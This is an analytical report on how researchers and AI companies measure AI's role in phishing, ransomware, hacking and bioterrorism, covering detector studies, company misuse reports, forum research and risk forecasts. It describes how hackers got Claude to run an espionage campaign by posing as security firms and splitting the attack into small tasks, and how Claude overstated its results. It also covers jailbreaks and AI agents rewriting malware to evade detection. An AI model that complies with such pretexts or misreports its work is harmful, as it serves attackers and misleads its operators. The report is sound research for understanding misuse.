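Nobody knows for certain which real phishing emails AI wrote, so researchers can't directly check a detector's answers. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), published by the email security company Barracuda, describes a partial solution that its researchers developed with colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They collected unsolicited and malicious emails sent from February 2022 to April 2025 and assumed that people had written all those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector flagged one of these older emails as AI-written, they counted it as a false positive.

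The researchers tested whether three detectors recognised AI text, using a varied set of emails they had generated with language models. They then ran the detectors on hundreds of thousands of real emails, and all three showed a steady rise in AI writing after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise detector, they estimated that by April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender typically poses as someone a company trusts and asks it for a payment.

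This is the best evidence available on how much malicious email AI writes, though it has limits. The false-positive rate comes from 2022, and people's writing may have changed since then, for example as they started using grammar software. The detection rate comes from emails the researchers generated, but criminals may use other models or edit the results. The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda caught.

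The share of emails written with AI can also differ from the share of spammers who use it. The researchers found signs that spammers use AI to produce many versions of one message. If nine spammers each send 100 emails without AI and a tenth spammer sends 900 with it, AI writes half the emails but only one in ten spammers uses it.

### Other measurements from 2025 and 2026

Other published shares range from 4% to over 80%. BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports a figure from the security company VIPRE for business email compromise (BEC) that is nearly three times Columbia and Barracuda's. VIPRE's figure seems to include emails only partly written by AI.

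An industry report gives a still higher figure, 82.6%. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites it as the share of phishing emails that "showed signs of AI use". *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that 82.6% of attacks between September 2024 and February 2025 "incorporated artificial intelligence". According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026), the software company Kaseya cited 83%, probably the same figure rounded, when it said AI-generated phishing had become "the baseline".

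Hoxhunt measured only phishing emails that got past companies' filters and that employees then reported. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) put the AI share of these emails at under 5% in each of the first eleven months of 2025. The share rose from 4% in November to 56% in December.

| Emails examined | Period | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spam (Barracuda) | April 2025 | at least 51% |
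| Business email compromise (Barracuda) | April 2025 | at least 14% |
| Business email compromise (VIPRE, in BetaNews) | not stated | 40% |
| Phishing (industry report, in Chen and colleagues) | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |
| Reported phishing (Baker and Cartier) | November 2025 | 4% |
| Reported phishing (Baker and Cartier) | December 2025 | 56% |
| Reported phishing (Baker and Cartier) | January 2026 | 40% |

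In early 2025, AI was involved in more than 80% of phishing by one measure and less than 5% by another. Part of the gap may be real, because filters may stop a larger share of AI-written messages than of other messages. But the methods differ too much to combine the figures into a trend.

Hoxhunt's analysts looked for visible signs of AI, such as emojis beside instructions, rounded buttons, polished grammar and neat labels in the code behind an email. They don't report testing how often human-made emails have the same features, so nobody can apply the correction formula. By relying on these signs, they would also miss a plain chatbot-written email, so the 4% could be far too low.

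A single supplier could have caused much of the December jump. Many offenders buy phishing kits with ready-made templates. If the maker of a popular kit redesigned its templates with AI, emails from thousands of customers would show signs of AI, even if none of them had used it. November's sample was also smaller than the later ones, although its 4% was similar to earlier months.

### The MIT paper on AI-driven ransomware

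Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) stated in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. This much-repeated figure did not depend on evidence from individual attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

One study listed criminal and state-backed groups that its researchers believed used AI, including eight ransomware groups, and counted every recorded attack by those eight as the work of an AI-enabled group. LockBit accounted for 815 attacks, RansomHub for 548 and Akira for 314. Together, the eight groups carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%. Under this method, all 815 LockBit attacks would count even if the group had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

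The figure of 2,811 attacks exactly matches the 2024 total for the ten groups that the paper lists as the top ten associated with AI, so it does not cover all ransomware attacks in the period. Eight of the ten also appear on the paper's list of groups that use AI. The other two, Play and Medusa, do not, and they carried out 539 of the attacks. The 80.83% is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by the ten chosen groups. Fortinet's later victim count and the growth rates from Chainalysis and TRM Labs together imply roughly 5,200 to 5,600 ransomware victims in 2024. On that basis, the eight groups would account for a little over 40% of ransomware even if they had used AI in every attack.

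The evidence for labelling some groups as AI users was weak. For Akira, the paper cites an article that described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the 314 Akira attacks in the paper took place in 2024. The evidence for FunkSec is stronger, but the group carried out only 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, but both were self-spreading programs from 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT.

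Journalists repeated the figure with more confidence than the method justified. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont monitored many of the groups and denied that they used AI as the paper described. He also objected that the paper called the Emotet malware AI-driven, when he said it had not existed for years. The security expert Marcus Hutchins also ridiculed the method. According to Techzine, specialists could not tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved in the attacks.

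The way attackers broke in doesn't show whether they used AI afterwards, so one of Beaumont's arguments is less convincing. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he points out that companies investigating break-ins keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. FulcrumSec breaks in by simple methods like these, but it uses AI to analyse what it steals.

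MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel responded that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. The increase may well be real, but the paper's data don't show one. The same calculation for 2023 gives 2,262 of 2,751 attacks, or 82%, a slightly higher share than in 2024.

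### Why AI use does not establish uplift

Even if investigators could prove that AI wrote a phishing email, they would still need to know how well the offender would have done without it. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which emails that AI personalized using information from the web got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails. The advantage was similar whether people or AI had written the generic emails.

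The extra clicks therefore came from personalisation, and AI authorship alone made little difference. A perfect AI-text detector would flag both the generic and the personalised AI emails, but it wouldn't show which had helped the offender. The experiment also doesn't show that AI personalises better than a skilled person. AI's advantage may be that it is cheaper, since few gangs could pay someone to research 7,700 people.

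So far, criminals seem to use AI mostly to tidy up their emails. Barracuda found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but conveyed about the same urgency as human-written ones. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". In 2025, Baker and Cartier still saw many emails with placeholders that software had failed to replace with the victim's details.

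Hoxhunt's December jump allows a rough check on whether AI added to the amount of phishing. Suppose there were 100 phishing emails in November, 4 of them with signs of AI. If the other 96 continued as before, there would have to be about 122 emails with signs of AI in December for their share to reach 56%, and the total would have more than doubled. APWG counted 3% more phishing sites in December than in November, and 6% fewer email campaigns. The comparison is not conclusive, because APWG collects its data differently and emails per campaign may have risen, but it suggests that the emails with signs of AI mostly replaced other phishing emails.

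In other cases an attack may depend on AI and still earn the offender nothing. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, an extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. According to Uren, the software encrypted victims' files without keeping the keys, so nobody could recover them. The ransom note gave a payment address copied from an example in Bitcoin's documentation.

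The person behind JADEPUFFER could not have received any ransom, but the victims lost their files permanently. If that person could not have built ransomware without AI, then AI caused the entire loss. If they could have bought a working kit instead, AI may have reduced their income and made the damage worse, because a competent gang would have had decryption keys to sell to the victims.

To measure uplift, investigators would need a comparison as well as proof of AI use. For FulcrumSec, they could check whether companies that received an AI-assisted analysis of their stolen data paid more than similar companies that did not. Victims rarely publish what they paid, so only their negotiators or insurers are likely to have enough cases.

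### Why traces should become rarer

AI also writes a growing share of legitimate email, according to a detector that the email security company Mimecast ran on ordinary messages. Once a bank writes its own notices with AI, signs of AI in a message no longer help a customer or an investigator recognise a fake.

Detectors may also miss more AI-written text as models improve and offenders learn to ask for a less polished style. Suppose AI writes 30% of phishing emails in one year and 60% a few years later, while the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human-written emails in both years, the share it flags falls from 27.5% to 26%, even though the AI-written share has doubled. Adjusting the 26% for detector errors using the old detection rate would give an estimate of 28%, less than half the true share.

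For some kinds of crime, researchers already can't tell whether AI was used. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, the study of text-message scams, does not estimate AI's role because the researchers could not distinguish AI-written messages from human ones.

Investigators may also stop recording AI use even when they notice it. If most offenders use chatbots to write and translate, an officer with many open cases has little reason to note it each time, just as officers don't record that a fraudster used a spellchecker.

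Some traces of AI use could become more common. Malware that calls a model during an attack has to contain prompts or get them from somewhere, and AI agents can make odd mistakes, such as JADEPUFFER's payment address. But an offender who has AI write an ordinary program beforehand avoids leaving prompts, and better models should make fewer obvious mistakes. The number of known cases could therefore rise even as the share of AI use that anyone recognises falls.

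Measuring the decline in detection will become harder. The Columbia and Barracuda researchers could assume that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release. Anyone who wants newer human-written phishing emails to test a detector cannot identify them by date.

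## What do AI companies' records and criminals' own discussions show?

A company that runs an AI model can see misuse that victims can't. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for fifty love letters from a made-up engineer on an oil rig, the recipients see only the letters, but the company has a record of the request. Criminals' conversations on underground forums and in leaked chats show what offenders think of AI tools and what they use them for. Both sources give good evidence of how offenders use AI, but much weaker evidence of how many do so or how much harm it adds.

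### How a company finds and investigates an account

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds malicious accounts through automated detection and its own investigations. Investigators can then read the user's requests and any commands the model ran for them.

A single request to scan a network or test passwords often looks innocent, because security firms do this work every day. In 2025 a group of hackers split an attack into small tasks of this kind and told Claude that they worked for security firms. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity was sustained. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

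To link an account to harm, investigators must match its records with evidence from outside the company. This is easiest when the model worked directly on a victim's systems, since the logs may then contain the victim's name. Sometimes the model's output appears in public. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a propaganda campaign in which an X account, probably a fake one, posted an AI-edited picture of a data centre. Fraud is harder to trace, because OpenAI may have every love letter a fraudster requested without knowing whether anyone sent money.

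The holder of an account may also not be the attacker. In one series of break-ins, criminals used a victim's stolen access key for an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the service's records would have pointed first to the victim.

### Anthropic's map of 832 malicious accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised each account's activity, and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

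| What offenders used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 55% |
| Moving between computers inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most offenders therefore used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to find their way around a network they had already entered.

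Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100:

Risk score = threat (0–35) + model's contribution (0–35) + impact (0–30)

- Threat covers the offender's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- The model's contribution covers how far Claude could enable the requested harm, and how the offender used it. Tools that let Claude act on its own score highest.
- Impact covers the actual or potential consequences of Claude's involvement.

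Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to notice cases where one factor is missing or unknown. If someone uses Claude to write working malware but investigators find no victim, multiplying would give a score of zero, although Anthropic would still want to stop that person. The disadvantage of adding is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

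The score doesn't measure uplift either. Suppose an experienced spy scores 35 for threat, 10 for the model's contribution and 10 for impact, while a beginner scores 10, 30 and 10. The spy has the higher total, 55 against 50, even though Claude helped the beginner more. Guru and colleagues checked part of this problem by removing technical skill from the score, which hardly changed the ranking of accounts. But the threat component still includes intent and evasion, neither of which measures how much the model helped.

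The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could explain all of the increase. Suppose 3,000 low-risk and 1,500 riskier accounts misuse Claude in each half-year, and Anthropic at first catches 10% of both groups. It bans 300 low-risk and 150 riskier accounts, so 33% of the banned accounts are riskier. If new detectors then catch 25% of the riskier accounts and still 10% of the others, Anthropic bans 300 low-risk and 375 riskier accounts. The riskier share rises to 56%, even though offenders behave the same way as before.

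Some evidence suggests a real change. Offenders used Claude more for tasks that usually come after a break-in, such as listing the accounts on a network (up 8.9%), and less for developing tools (down 12%). These shifts are modest, and a detector aimed at hands-on hacking would produce the same pattern.

### Verizon's comparison with real breaches

Anthropic also shared its data with Verizon, which collects investigated incidents each year that show what happens to victims. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses 793 accounts from March 2025 to February 2026. Fewer than 1% (at most seven) had a high or critical risk score. The two samples largely overlap, so the rise that Guru and colleagues found must be almost entirely a shift from low to medium risk.

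To see whether AI was helping offenders do unusual things, Verizon's analysts looked at each technique that an offender had asked Claude about and counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by no more than one program or tool. The analysts concluded that AI's main effect is "currently operational", meaning that it automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

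This is good evidence that most offenders don't use AI to invent new attacks, but weaker evidence about the most capable offenders. Verizon's analysts note that they could find only techniques already in the catalogue, and the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack. If an agent carried out an attack using 30 familiar techniques with no human involved, the attack would still look ordinary by this measure.

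Verizon also compared offenders' AI-assisted techniques for breaking in against the ways real breaches began. Phishing made up 44% of those techniques, but its share of breaches had barely changed in several years. Verizon's analysts suggest that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful, but that fraud against individuals, which their data don't cover, could have become more so.

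However, a share can stay steady while the number of cases rises. If phishing causes 160 of 1,000 breaches one year and 240 of 1,500 the next, its share is 16% in both years, but the number has risen by half. The periods also differ, because the breaches in Verizon's data took place between November 2024 and October 2025. They overlap with only eight months of the Anthropic data and include nothing from 2026.

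Exploiting software flaws made up another 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking in. This method did become more common in the breach data, appearing in 32% of breaches, up from 18% a year earlier. AI may have contributed to the rise, but so may slower repairs. The typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to fix, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before.

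### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025

The best-known case from a company's records is the attack by the hackers who posed as security staff. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

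The hackers connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and gave it a target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The hackers approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

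Claude also made mistakes that limited its usefulness. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

Security specialists objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack (such as the internet addresses used) that other defenders can search for in their own systems. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, who had already criticised the MIT ransomware paper, also objected to the missing indicators in CyberScoop. He added that the group's techniques were all off the shelf and that it could have done the same with existing tools.

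The second objection doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, which also describes the tools as standard and mostly open source. Anthropic claimed that AI had taken over the work of operating them. The lack of indicators is the more serious objection. SC Media listed technical indicators, third-party validation and government statements as the usual forms of confirmation for an incident of this size.

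In a later account from Anthropic, Guru and colleagues describe how Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected access keys from inside the network and used them to reach other systems. They gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts. These details also come from Anthropic's logs, and nobody outside the company appears to have published evidence confirming the campaign.

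### Newer cases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's next major set of cases, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), is easier to check because the report includes indicators of compromise. One case concerns a Russian-speaking espionage group that attacked more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware, then rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The group also hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in a July report. That report supports Anthropic's account of the attack but doesn't by itself confirm how much of the work AI did.

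Other cases involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One suspected member broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and that every type of offender it investigated now uses the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign. It also warns that it chose these cases because they were notable and that they aren't typical of misuse.

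Google can combine records from its Gemini models with investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had moved from early experiments with AI to its "industrial-scale application". Google also reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a program that attacks a flaw for which no fix yet exists. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering it first. If so, the case adds nothing to total harm, but it suggests that Verizon's conclusion about familiar techniques may not hold for long.

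OpenAI's conclusions have been more restrained. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described offenders who "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. The company's February 2026 cases include romance scams, and its June report describes propagandists who used ChatGPT for routine tasks such as formatting spreadsheets and removing links from text.

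### What offenders write on underground forums

Forum posts don't depend on what a company detects or decides to publish. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025.

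Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. They picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and an AI model selected the other 2,603. The model's selection was misleading on its own because it consisted mostly of long discussions of AI-assisted programming, while the random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common.

Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption of hacking. Experienced programmers used chatbots to save time on routine code, much as they had previously used search engines. Beginners benefited little, partly because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong and could already get ready-made attack scripts. The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI to run ransomware or to manage networks of hijacked computers.

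AI made more difference in schemes that earn a little money many times over, such as spam websites that attract advertising, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even in these schemes, users complained of falling returns. Some romance scammers thought potential victims had become more suspicious, or were talking to chatbots instead. One seller of deepfake sexual content said that replying with a cloned voice helped people trust him.

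Forum posts also cast doubt on the importance of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which the OECD's monitor linked to the 389% rise in ransomware victims. Many people asked for free access to these tools, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. The apparent developers of one admitted that it offered nothing that people couldn't get from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety rules.

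Jailbreaks became harder to find. From late 2024, users complained that new ones usually stopped working within days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found these models slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that companies' restrictions hinder low-level offenders.

The researchers later extended the data to July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. If they collected both samples in the same way, AI-related threads appeared about four times as often in the added months as before. Offenders began using Claude widely for programming in early 2026, mostly for general code rather than for attacks. Many announced projects they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from them.

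These findings and Anthropic's claim that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated can both be true, because the two sources cover different people. If one beginner in a thousand managed a serious attack with AI, Anthropic's investigators would look for that person, while the forums would be full of complaints from the other 999. The forums are therefore the better guide to typical offenders, while company reports are more useful for learning what the most successful ones can do.

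Studies of open forums also miss criminals who talk only in private, and anyone with a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues respond that useful criminal techniques have usually led to a trade in tools and guides on the forums, and they found no such trade in AI hacking tools. Their argument is reasonable for common crimes but weaker for state-backed spies, who don't need to sell their methods.

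### The leaked BlackBasta chats

A leak from the ransomware group BlackBasta gives a rare view of criminals' private conversations. It contains more than 200,000 messages from September 2023 to September 2024, according to TechSpot. They were published by an unknown person who claimed to be retaliating for the group's attacks on Russian banks.

Members discussed using ChatGPT to write phishing messages, fix faulty code and check stolen email addresses, tasks that RUSI describes as mundane. Health-ISAC (2025), through which health companies share warnings about attacks, lists ChatGPT among the tools that members mentioned often, alongside a business directory and standard hacking software. Abnormal AI (2025), a security company, goes further and says the same chats confirm that the group was "operationalizing" AI.

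The two interpretations are compatible, since a group can use a chatbot regularly for mundane work. The messages are stronger evidence than FulcrumSec's boasts to its victims, because BlackBasta's members were writing to each other and had less reason to exaggerate. But the messages don't show whether using ChatGPT gained the group any extra victims. They also end in September 2024, a year before the espionage campaign in which Claude carried out most of the work, so they can't show how ransomware groups use newer AI agents.

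Abnormal AI also reports that the group used stolen ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI might have seen a paying customer whose habits had suddenly changed, with nothing to link the account to a ransomware group.

### How much misuse the companies miss

Each company's records mainly cover its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use several AI models at different stages of an operation. A fraudster might plan a scam with Claude, translate the messages with ChatGPT and create a profile picture with an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI would each see part of the scam, and nobody would have a record of the picture. If both companies banned the fraudster, adding their figures would count the same person twice.

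Bans can also move misuse to models the company can't monitor. If 30 of 100 banned offenders switch to open-weight models, the company will record less misuse, but those 30 may be doing as much harm as before.

Companies also decide which cases to publish, and they may prefer not to publicise one that their safeguards handled badly. Hughes and colleagues note that AI companies generally don't release the data behind their reports, so outsiders can't see what was left out. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to the amount of misuse. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure could rise simply because the company hired more investigators.

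A company could estimate how much it misses on its own service by comparing two separate methods of detection. Biologists use the same approach to count animals they can't all catch:

Estimated total = (found by method A × found by method B) ÷ found by both

Suppose automated detection finds 400 malicious accounts, investigators working from outside tips find 300, and 120 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 120, or 1,000 accounts, of which the company has found 580 and missed 420. The true number would probably be higher, because a careful offender is likely to escape both methods. Even so, publishing such an estimate every year would help outsiders tell a rise in misuse from an improvement in detection.

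It would still not show how much harm AI caused. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. For example, it reports that one ShinyHunters break-in went from first access to mass data theft in only hours. To know whether that was fast, Anthropic would need the times of similar break-ins without AI, and it acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for weak systems before they had AI. Google is better placed to make this comparison. It could identify break-ins investigated by Mandiant in which the attackers had used Gemini, then check whether they were faster or more damaging than similar break-ins with no sign of AI. Some attackers in the second group would have used AI without being detected, which would make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

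## What can either approach show about biological attacks?

Biological attacks are too rare for a yearly total to show whether AI is making them more common. The FBI receives about a million complaints of online crime a year, while researchers know of roughly one biological attack or attempt a year worldwide. Fraud losses also come from a huge number of mostly small cases, whereas most of the danger from biological attacks is that a single deliberate release of a contagious disease could spread widely. No terrorist or criminal is known to have caused such an outbreak.

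### Attacks, attempts and hoaxes since 1900

The main public dataset comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It lists cases, drawn from news reports and other open sources, in which terrorists, insurgents or other ideologically motivated people used or pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 such events between 1990 and 2024. About 132 involved a biological agent, and 28 of those (about one in five) led to an attack or an attempted attack, compared with about half of the chemical cases.

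Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the dataset has used a toxin, a poison that a living organism produces. Toxins can't spread from person to person, so we can learn little from these cases about the risk of an epidemic. Casualties have been low. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 19 deaths and 59 injuries in 123 biological events from 1990 to 2020, based on an earlier version of the data.

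Binder combines attacks with attempts and gives no separate figure for hoaxes. Carus's 1998 survey, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, later extended to the end of 2000, shows how much hoaxes can matter.

| Confirmed cases, 1900 to 2000 | Number |
|---|---|
| Acquired an agent and used it or tried to | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 12 |
| Showed an interest | 10 |
| Made a threat or carried out a hoax | 137 |
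| Total | 180 |

Of the 180 cases, 9 took place in the 1980s and 153 in the 1990s. Counting all of them gives a 17-fold increase. But in 94 of the 1990s cases, Carus could not tell whether the offender was a terrorist or an ordinary criminal, and nearly all of those 94 were anthrax hoaxes.

The number of biological attacks counted also depends on the definition of an attack. START's main dataset leaves out purely criminal cases, including four of the five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012. Binder's team has begun a separate list of criminal events, which mostly covers 2014 to 2023 and includes nine biological attacks or attempts. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of between 0.35 and 3.5 incidents a year.

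Even with a fixed definition, a large change in the rate can go undetected when attacks are so rare. START recorded 28 attacks and attempts in 35 years, an average of 0.8 a year, or four every five years. If AI doubled the rate, the five-year average would be eight. But at the old rate, about 5% of five-year periods would have eight or more by chance. A researcher who required at least nine in five years before concluding that the rate had risen would miss the doubling about 60% of the time. Attacks also come in clusters, because one group often carries out several, and this makes the test even weaker.

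The terrorism researcher Adam Dolnik shows how small counts can mislead with the example of nuclear incidents, which doubled in 2001 but increased by only two cases. He also warns against assuming that an event will not happen because it has not happened yet. For AI, a further problem is that the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its latest update as the end of 2024, so the data contain nothing from the two years in which AI models became much better at biology.

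### What a quiet decade would show

Because there are so few past cases, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

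The median expert put the probability at 0.3%. The researchers then asked what it would be if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The median rose to 1.5%.

A fivefold increase in the risk of mass death would be extremely important, but hardly anyone would see it in the record. If the annual probability p stays constant, then:

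Chance of no event in n years = (1 − p)ⁿ

| | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no event in 10 years | 97% | 86% |
| Chance of at least one event in 10 years | 3% | 14% |
| Years needed for a 95% chance of at least one event | about 1,000 | about 200 |

Suppose a minister thinks the two rates are equally likely. Ten years without an epidemic of this kind should raise the minister's probability for the lower rate from 50% to only 53% (0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.86)). It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to make the lower rate 20 times as likely as the higher one.

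An epidemic would be much more informative. If at least one occurred within the decade, the probability of the higher rate would rise from 50% to about 83%. But more than 100,000 people would have died by then, and the minister still wouldn't know whether AI was involved.

Because each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, a 0.3% annual risk means an average of at least 300 deaths a year, and a 1.5% risk means at least 1,500. At either rate, though, there would be no deaths in almost every year.

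### How reliable the forecasts are

The 1.5% forecast was conditional on AI matching the virologists on the test. Most participants expected that to happen only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. Experts who imagined AI passing the test so soon may also have imagined faster progress in general, or weaker safeguards, and raised their forecasts partly for those reasons. The difference between 0.3% and 1.5% therefore can't be treated as the risk that AI alone would add.

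A later survey suggests that forecasters did not move to the higher figure. After o3 had passed the test, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, and this 200-fold disagreement about the baseline is far larger than the fivefold effect of AI in the first study.

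The outcome in this survey also included laboratory accidents, so only part of the 0.3% is a baseline for deliberate attacks. An AI system that helped would-be attackers wouldn't necessarily make accidents more common.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models one kind of attack, in which one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. The model starts with the number of people who might have the necessary skills. It then estimates how many could do the laboratory work, how many would escape detection, how many would try, and how often an attack would cause an epidemic.

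Righetti, who also worked on GovAI's cybercrime estimate, then considers AI that coaches people in laboratory work and helps them plan. One condition of this scenario is that the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points. The central estimate of the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% with this AI. The 90% ranges overlap heavily, at 0.02% to 1.4% without it and 0.15% to 13% with it. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

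Righetti's model also shows why failed attacks deserve attention, since it assumes that only about one attack in five would start an epidemic. Its central estimates therefore imply that the annual probability of such an attack, successful or not, is about 0.75% at the baseline and 5% with the AI.

| Chance that ten years pass without | Baseline | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An epidemic from such an attack | 98.5% | 90% |
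| Any such attack, including failures | 93% | 60% |

Counting failed attacks would distinguish the two cases much better, if somebody noticed the failures. An attacker whose virus infects nobody may leave nothing for doctors to find.

The forecasts are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That figure dropped to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The experts could be right that these safeguards would remove most of the added risk even if all their numbers are wrong.

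### Natural, accidental or deliberate

If an epidemic occurred, investigators would have to work out whether anyone had caused it. They would be suspicious if a disease appeared far from its usual range, or if the same strain appeared in several distant places at once, but travellers and traded animals can also carry a disease a long way. A laboratory accident may look like a natural outbreak if the laboratory was studying a local virus, and an accident and an attack may involve the same strain. Five years after COVID-19 appeared, scientists and governments still disagreed about whether it had come from an animal or a laboratory.

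Genetic analysis can help investigators narrow down a germ's origin. They can compare its genome with those of known strains to find its closest relatives. They can also look for signs that somebody altered it, such as a stretch of DNA that does not occur naturally in that organism. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity threats, warns that attackers could engineer biological agents to be hard to detect and attribute.

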